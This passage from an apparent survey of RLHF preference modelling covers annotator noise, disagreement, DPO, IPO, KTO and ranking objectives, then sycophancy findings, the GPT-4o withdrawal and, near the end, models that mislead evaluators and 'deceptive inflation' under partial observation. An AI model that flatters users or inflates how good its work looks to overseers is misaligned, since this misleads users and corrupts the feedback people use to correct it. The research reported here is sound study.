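A defender of the standard model can reply that random utility models describe this kind of instability. On this view, someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward gap of 1.1, and training on it is reasonable.

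Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. A person may sometimes see a neutral reply as balanced and sometimes as evasive, and the percentage then reflects how much each consideration matters to her. They don't accept it for non-attitudes, where there is no preference to measure, or for variation that follows the wording or the order of the options, which is an artifact that a reward model shouldn't learn. They also object to more elaborate noise models, with separate terms for each annotator and item, because these still treat both problems as noise. In their view, the label should be discarded when it reflects a non-attitude, and the task should be fixed when it produces an artifact.

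The point about wording and order seems stronger than the point about people without opinions. Their random answers weaken the signal, much as random swaps do, but don't change its direction. A 75% preference for answer A, however, is hard to interpret without knowing which contexts produced it. For example, an annotator who always picks the answer on the left will choose A 75% of the time if A is on the left 75% of the time.

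### Disagreement between annotators

Two annotators may disagree because one or both are answering at random, or because they have stable preferences that differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs. The two can be hard to separate because, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out, ambiguous language can lead different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways.

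Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

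| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Refusals also divided people. In a fifth of the MultiPref cases, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's label. The distributional reward models described earlier are one response to this problem, and Zhang and colleagues build their own version.

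This is good evidence that much disagreement has understandable causes. It is weaker evidence that each person's preference is stable, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, and the annotators didn't judge the same pair again later, when they might have chosen differently.

Stable labels also don't necessarily measure what the developer wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer the same way every time. But they may not differ in values at all, so the right fix would be a clearer question rather than a personalised reward model for each of them.

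### Preference collection as a survey

Survey researchers have dealt with these problems for decades. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is part survey, because it elicits and combines people's judgments, and part content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards on whether the questions measure the intended concept, whose opinions the sample represents, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

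They also stress that developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is. A label can then be stable because the annotator is following a rubric, and reflect little of the annotator's own preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the opposite approach in the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 annotators in five countries were instructed to follow their own opinions.

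How much instability matters depends on the role the developer wants annotators to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgments, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators whose judgments have authority in themselves. If annotators only extend the designers' judgments, it hardly matters whether they have stable opinions of their own, provided they apply the designers' standard reliably. An opinion invented to finish the task is a much bigger problem if the annotator's judgment is supposed to have authority.

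People may also answer differently because they know how their answers will be used. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers rejected more unfair ones, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training. They kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers had told them their choices would no longer train an AI.

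A reward function fitted to those choices would overstate what people normally give up for fairness. But a developer who wants to know how an AI *should* behave might reasonably prefer the answers people give when they are thinking about that. The experiment used a money game, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when people compare chatbot answers.

### Repeated items, reordered options and "no preference"

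Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers show each annotator 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and flag people who often contradict themselves. They estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 annotation job would add $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify only the most erratic annotators. On 20 repeats, an annotator answering at random would match their earlier answer about 10 times, and one who picks the better answer 73% of the time would match about 12 times. That difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating pairs with an obvious winner would work better, because an annotator who gets those right 95% of the time would match about 18 times. However, developers would learn little from such pairs about the contested questions where non-attitudes are most worrying.

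Reordering the options takes little effort, and its effect is easier to predict. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and being on the left adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. Annotators pick A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If each order is equally common, A wins 69% overall, and the fitted reward gap is 0.8. Randomising the order keeps the position effect from favouring either answer, though it shrinks the gap a little. Showing some annotators both orders would also identify those who mostly choose by position. Researchers can test wording the same way by showing different annotators different versions of a question, but they first have to write versions that are equivalent.

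A "no preference" or "can't judge" option gives people without an opinion an alternative to making one up. Christiano and colleagues gave their annotators such an option. Survey researchers have found that offering "I don't know" changes the distribution of answers dramatically, but that doesn't prove that the remaining labels train a better model. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency helps. The evidence that changing the question improves a trained policy comes mainly from small games such as the delivery task, where people had agreed on the scores.

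Language models' labels can also be unstable. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them first give only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched its choice about 91% of the time.

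## Training comparisons of other preference models

Researchers can test an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model by training a system with it and checking whether the system improves. They usually train copies of one language model on the same labels, each with a different objective, and compare the copies' answers. This shows which objective is more useful, but it shows how people judge only if the objectives differ only in their preference model. They usually differ in several other ways.

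### Direct preference optimization

Most of these comparisons use direct preference optimization (DPO) as the baseline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the earlier formula for the best policy under the drift penalty. Written out with the total Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

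Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward function for which a given policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it is very expensive to estimate. But two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the annotator's β set to 1, gives

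P(A preferred to B) = logistic( λ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss has the same form as before, but training now adjusts the policy itself.

DPO runs the earlier calculation from reward gaps to policies in reverse. With λ = 0.5, if training has made A 7.4 times as likely as B, starting from equal, the implied reward gap is 0.5 × log 7.4 = 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 73%. Rafailov and colleagues themselves call the procedure equivalent to fitting a reparametrised Bradley–Terry model, so DPO keeps every assumption about how rewards produce choices. (Contrastive preference learning makes a similar substitution in the regret model.)

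The equivalence holds if the policy can be any rule, but a real network can represent only some policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO as a fit restricted to the rewards that such a network can imply. Suppose, for example, that the true reward gap is 2 for one prompt and 0 for another, but the network has a single adjustable number that sets both gaps. With equal data from the two prompts, DPO learns a gap of 0.8 for both. If nine-tenths of the data come from the first prompt, it learns a gap of 1.7 for both. A separate reward model that could represent both gaps would learn them correctly from either dataset.

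### When one answer always wins

Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that DPO still substitutes rewards for pairwise preferences. This goes badly wrong when annotators always choose the same answer. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate of 100% requires an infinite reward gap. If annotators choose A with probability p, DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by

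(p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

As p approaches 1, this grows without limit for any λ, so the policy stops writing B however heavily the developer penalises drift.

Preference data often look unanimous even though people's preferences rarely are. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that datasets commonly contain only two responses per prompt. If a pair has only one label, the recorded win rate is 100% even if 27% of people would have chosen the other response. In practice, training stops before any reward gap becomes infinite, and labels on similar prompts counteract each other, so how far the model drifts depends partly on when the developer stops training.

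Azar and colleagues proposed a more general objective:

choose π to maximise the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − λ × (divergence of π from π₀)

The policy writes y, a fixed source supplies the rival answer y′, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), the objective is the same as in RLHF and DPO, although *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that this equivalence requires the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues chose Ψ(q) = q instead and called the result identity preference optimization (IPO). The penalty always has some effect in IPO because a win rate can never exceed 1, whereas the log-odds of a certain win are infinite.

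Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the original model writes each half the time and also supplies the rivals, and λ = 0.5. The best policies are then:

| How often annotators choose A | How often the DPO policy writes A | How often the IPO policy writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 88% | 61% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% |

The table exaggerates the difference between IPO and DPO because the same λ restrains IPO more strongly. When IPO's λ is lowered to about 0.115, IPO matches DPO in the first row and writes A 98.7% of the time, rather than always, in the last row.

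IPO's loss for one comparison is a squared error:

loss = ( log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) − 1/(2λ) )²

With λ = 0.5, the target is 1, so training stops once the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of 2.7. If 27% of annotators choose B, their labels have a target of −1, and the result settles at 0.46, which gives the 61% in the table.

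IPO does not assume a particular formula linking utilities to choices, but it still gives each answer a single score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) expresses this score as the answer's average win rate against answers from the original model. This is again the Borda count, which standard reward models also rank answers by, given unlimited data. IPO therefore changes the gaps between answers more than their order, and it would still favour the answer that 55% of people slightly prefer and 45% hate. The average win rate also depends on the comparison answers, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's formula to study how the choice of sampled answers affects the policy. If the comparison answers come from the policy being trained, IPO becomes equivalent to a form of Nash learning.

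The squared loss has two further limits. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers. If both started at 10%, training could reach the target by cutting A to 0.27% and B to 0.1%, and the lost probability would go to answers no annotator had seen. DPO has the same weakness. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the second limit, which is that the target is relative to the original model. If that model wrote B ten times as often as A, a policy that hits the target exactly still writes B 3.7 times as often as A.

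Azar and colleagues tested IPO against DPO on small synthetic problems, where DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. This result supports their mathematical argument but doesn't show that IPO produces better chatbots.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

IPO changes how training uses win rates. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) starts from a different account of how people value things, which is prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, that each further unit of gain or loss matters less, and that losses weigh more than equal gains. For the median participant in their 1992 study of gambles, the value of an outcome z was

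(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

where z₀ is the reference point. Winning £100 has a value of 57.5 and losing £100 a value of −129.5, so a coin toss for £100 either way is a bad bet. The prize would have to be about £251 to make up for the possible loss. (The full theory also covers how people distort probabilities, which KTO leaves out because annotators never see a model's full range of answers.)

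Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the sum of money with r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which measures how much likelier training has made an answer. They also replaced the powers, which made training numerically unstable, with a logistic curve. An annotator labels a single answer good or bad, and training maximises the average of

w_good × logistic(s(r − z₀)) for a good answer

w_bad × logistic(s(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

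Here s sets how quickly the value levels off, and the weights set how much good and bad answers count. The reference point z₀ is the policy's divergence from the original model, measured as the average of r over the policy's own answers. Suppose s = 1, both weights are 1 and z₀ = 0.5. A good answer that has become ten times as likely has r = 2.3 and a value of 0.86. If training achieves this crudely, in a way that also changes everything else the policy writes, z₀ rises and cancels the gain. The researchers' intuition is that the policy must therefore learn what specifically makes an answer good. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

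Labels on single answers are cheaper to collect than comparisons, and users can give them with a thumbs-up button. To compare KTO with DPO on existing data, *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* splits each pair and labels the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad, which it calls a naive assumption made for simplicity.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) with direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge their outputs against reference answers. The two methods did about equally well on models first trained on demonstrations. Without that initial training, KTO did better on three Llama models, significantly so on two. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. KTO also matched or beat DPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model after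 the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers from KTO's training data.

The largest gains came from training the Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
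| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, bad answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

### Whether KTO's results support prospect theory

The table gives reasons to doubt that KTO's advantage arises because annotators judge as prospect theory describes. A version of KTO with DPO's curve keeps KTO's single labels but scores only 2.5 points above DPO on maths and slightly below it on reasoning. Most of KTO's advantage therefore comes from the shape of its curve, and little from the data format.

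KTO's logistic curve flattens in both directions, much as prospect theory requires, but a statistician might choose the same shape to limit the effect of wrong labels. When an answer labelled good has become very unlikely under the model, the Bradley–Terry loss produces a large update to correct the apparent mistake, whereas KTO produces a very small one. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results, and expect DPO to do better on data with little noise and few contradictions. KTO's improvements could therefore come from its tolerance of noisy labels, regardless of how people perceive gains and losses.

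Loss aversion is a more distinctive prediction, and the evidence goes against it. Standard KTO weights good and bad answers equally, so it has no loss aversion. Doubling the weight of bad answers, which brings the ratio close to the 2.25 found for gambles, lowered both scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that bad answers might deserve more weight when a developer is trying to prevent toxic output. The best weights therefore depend on the test as well as on the annotators. The researchers are also almost certain that people value text differently from gambles.

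Other results show that a training score is weak evidence about the preference model. In the same experiments, a simplified form of PPO that gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1 matched DPO on all but the largest Llama model, without learning any rewards. Raheja and Pochhi write that another method, SimPO, outperforms DPO, although both use Bradley–Terry. SimPO drops the original model from the loss, divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and requires a minimum gap between the resulting values for the two answers.

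A more direct test would fit several preference models to the same people's choices and compare how well they predict other choices not used in the fitting, as Knox and colleagues did with the delivery game. A thirteen-point gain in school maths is useful to a developer, but arithmetic problems don't show how annotators value answers.

### Ties, ratings and strength of preference

Changing what the labels record may help more than changing the curve. A tie, for example, is evidence that two answers are close. A model can include ties by assuming that annotators declare one whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold t:

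P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) − t)

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance of choosing B, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With t = 0.5, two equally good answers tie 24% of the time, while a reward gap of 2 lowers this to 11%. Training on ties therefore pulls scores together, by an amount that depends on the threshold. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to data that includes ties.

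Preferences also vary in strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, without assuming an exact relation between the signal and the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, but only within groups where the signal means roughly the same thing, such as one annotator's answers. It then trains the reward model so that its reward gaps reproduce the ranking. An imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 is always ranked last, which makes training favour positive gaps.

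The probability of a ranking follows Luce's rule, applied to gaps. Suppose an annotator preferred A to B strongly and C to D weakly. If the model's gaps are 2 and 1, the probability of the observed ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.49

If the gaps are 1 and 2, it falls to 0.22. Under Bradley–Terry, the two sets of gaps would be equally good, because both predict the right winners with the same probabilities. With one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

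The researchers tested it on MultiPref, the dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, and repeated each training run 30 times. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.41). Response times did poorly, which is discouraging for Xing's proposal to record them. However, MultiPref's annotators also had to explain and categorise their choices, which may have obscured how long each choice took.

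The three points are decent evidence that the extra information helps. But agreement among four people doesn't measure how strongly any one of them prefers an answer, since all four might prefer it only slightly. It also requires four labels per pair. Even rankings by random strength beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on MultiPref's own test pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so some of the improvement on MultiPref's pairs came from the form of the loss. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language model with the resulting rewards. In simulated control tasks, the policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

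*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses ordinary comparisons but a different reward model. Like the categorical model described earlier, it gives each answer a probability for every rating, in this case from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the chance that A's rating is higher than B's. If A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 4, and B is certain to get a 6, A wins 60% of the time.

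The paper's main reported gain is 2.9–7.4% over earlier reward models, but those used different underlying language models. When the researchers changed only the loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, the gain over Bradley–Terry was 1.1–2.1%. They also tried labelling answers as good, normal or bad, which constrains the ratings directly. On role-play conversations, combining these labels with unlabelled general data raised the overall score from 68.1% to 70.2%. On four general benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. An AI system had produced most of the quality labels in that case, with simple manual corrections.

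### Tuning and the choice of judge

Comparisons between objectives also depend on how carefully researchers tune each one. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran every method at DPO's default learning rate, although they found that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. This may have put KTO at a disadvantage, but DPO's default may not have suited these datasets either. Changing KTO's s from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered its maths score from 54 to 45, a drop two-thirds as large as its lead over DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DPO is also highly sensitive to λ, particularly when the quality of the pairs varies.

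A fair comparison would give each objective the same number of trial runs, choose its settings on one set of data and score it on another. Training time also needs to be chosen carefully, because in the ResponseRank experiments Bradley–Terry did better on MultiPref after two passes through the data and better on RewardBench 2 after three. DPO and PPO-based RLHF are harder to compare because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO trains on answers the policy has just written. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that DPO and IPO need data covering the answers of every possible policy, whereas methods such as PPO need coverage only of the best policy's answers. A difference in their results may therefore come from the data rather than the preference model.

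Even when methods are tuned equally, the result of a comparison can depend on who judges the trained models. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers often score these models by how frequently human raters or a judge model prefer their answers. Suppose annotators tend to prefer confident answers even when they contain a mistake, and the raters share this tendency. If 60% of raters choose the confident answer over a corrected one, a method that learns the annotators' bias wins 60% of the comparisons against a method that removes it. Replacing the raters with a language model helps only if the model lacks the bias.

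The instructions to the judge also affect the results. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, and DPO without the initial round of training produced much longer, rambling answers. Some of KTO's advantage in that setting may therefore reflect length. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones in their checks, and KTO's lead was larger with human judges, but human judges can share the annotators' biases. Tests with verifiable answers, such as maths problems, avoid this problem, but they don't cover tone, tact and taste, for which developers need people's preferences.

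## What trained and deployed models show about annotators' judgments

If annotators consistently favour something other than quality, such as flattery, a policy trained on their labels should learn to produce it. Researchers can therefore look for annotators' errors in finished models. But a chatbot may also have learned flattery from its pretraining text, written demonstrations or an AI judge. Even if the flattery came from the labels, the preference model may not be at fault, because Bradley–Terry can fit a consistent bias perfectly.

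A model's style is also a poor guide to how annotators write. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers written by people, giving more weight to those that readers had voted for. Unseen human answers became less probable under the model, and the same happened when unpopular answers got more weight. A chatbot can therefore sound unlike a person even when all its labels and training answers came from people.

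The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

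"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference labels encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the study then fitted a weight to each feature to predict the annotators' choices from these differences. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

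Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held a misconception. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They hadn't stated the misconception themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from failing to spot a falsehood than from wanting flattery.

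Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise text that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistake less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and its reward model was trained partly on AI judgments. These results suggest that human labels contribute to sycophancy, but they don't separate the effect of the labels from other causes.

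Agreeing with the user is also often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate how much answers in three datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Each gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

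| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and a little over 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that annotators like agreement, is too broad. The strongest support for it comes from Chatbot Arena, where users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Those users were judging answers in their own conversations, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user.

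The researchers didn't train a model on these labels, but they point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with true claims might learn to agree with false ones too.

### How training enlarges a small tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight preference in the labels can become a strong habit in the policy. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under the penalised objective described earlier, the best policy satisfies

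new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/λ) over correcting answers)

where the original model's probabilities determine both averages, and a lower λ means stronger optimization.

Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry is a reward gap of 0.2. If the original model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 39% of the time at λ = 0.5, 76% at λ = 0.1 and 96% at λ = 0.05. A model that already reliably corrects users changes less. If it agreed 1% of the time at first, it would agree 7% of the time at λ = 0.1.

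When rewards vary within each group, whether training raises or lowers the rate of agreement can depend on λ. Suppose every correction has reward 0, while 90% of the agreeing answers are subtle flattery with reward 0.2 and 10% are crude flattery with reward −4.6. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward than corrections, and at λ = 5 agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29.5%. At λ = 0.1 it rises to 74%, because the policy stops writing crude flattery and writes far more subtle flattery. A developer who checked only lightly trained models would miss this rise.

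Shapira and colleagues then connect the rewards to the annotators' labels. They take all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average is positive exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average reward, in which case weak optimization increases sycophancy.

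If people's preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, the labels can favour agreement while the learned reward favours correction. The researchers prove that this can't happen when the average log-odds exceed

ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and δ is a number such that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.22. The 55% preference in the example gives log-odds of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

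To measure how often reward models favor sycophantic answers, the researchers added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers increased sycophancy, and the increase grew with the number of candidates. On the other prompts, this selection reduced sycophancy. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

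This is good evidence that a reward model's bias predicts the direction in which optimization will change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the researchers measured reward models rather than the labels used to train them. For most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, and in the 55% example the penalty would be 0.2. To apply it, a developer would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, even when an answer only hints at it. They didn't train a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

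They conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who shares a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. Lambert mentions the same concern in *Preference Data*. Separating the two roles is awkward in long conversations, since whoever writes the next message has to have read the last answer.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

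In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

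User ratings also influenced the decision to release. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage looked favourable. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well when more users rate it, so the trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

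In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who rates an answer straight after reading it can't know how its advice will turn out. In experiments reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

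The episode is strong evidence that favourable ratings can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence about how the ratings affected training, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including changes to memory and to how recent the data were, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't describe how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into rewards, so we can't use the episode to test any particular preference model.

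Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured sycophancy in 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote prompts designed to provoke it and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. When the models had no information about the user, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

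The users were synthetic and the prompts deliberately difficult, so these aren't the rates to expect in ordinary conversations. The profile experiment does show that text the developer puts before the question can make the same trained model more sycophantic. Researchers who see a deployed assistant agree too readily therefore need to rule out its memory of the user as the cause before they attribute the behavior to its training labels.

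### Length and persuasive writing

The formula for the odds of agreeing also applies to other features of an answer. If annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, training will favour long answers as strongly as it favoured agreement in the earlier example. Lambert lists long-windedness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into models, and considers them easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

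Measuring the effect of length is harder, because a longer answer may also be better. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models for HH-RLHF four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' ability to tell preferred from rejected answers rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each input had only a weak effect by itself, so the result doesn't show that annotators mainly reward length.

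Differences in length between answers can also give a false impression of what people prefer. Yuan and colleagues found that people had a weak tendency to prefer answers that resembled human writing, but this tendency disappeared or reversed when they compared only answers of similar length.

Reward models can also favour an answer because it sounds well argued. On the misconceptions described earlier, Claude 2's reward model scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25% when the selection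 always favoured the truth, so truthful answers were available that the reward model did not select.

Training can make annotators' judgments worse if the policy learns to write answers whose faults they miss. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that trained models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers to questions and programming tasks. This raised people's approval beyond what the answers' quality justified.

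### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators sometimes make mistakes because they can't see the evidence they need. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so people rewarded it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases by assuming that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges by the average reward under that belief. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this believed reward replaces the actual reward. Standard RLHF therefore trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks. The researchers define two resulting failures, each in comparison with a policy that is truly best:

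- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases how much the evaluator overestimates it, and looks better as a result.
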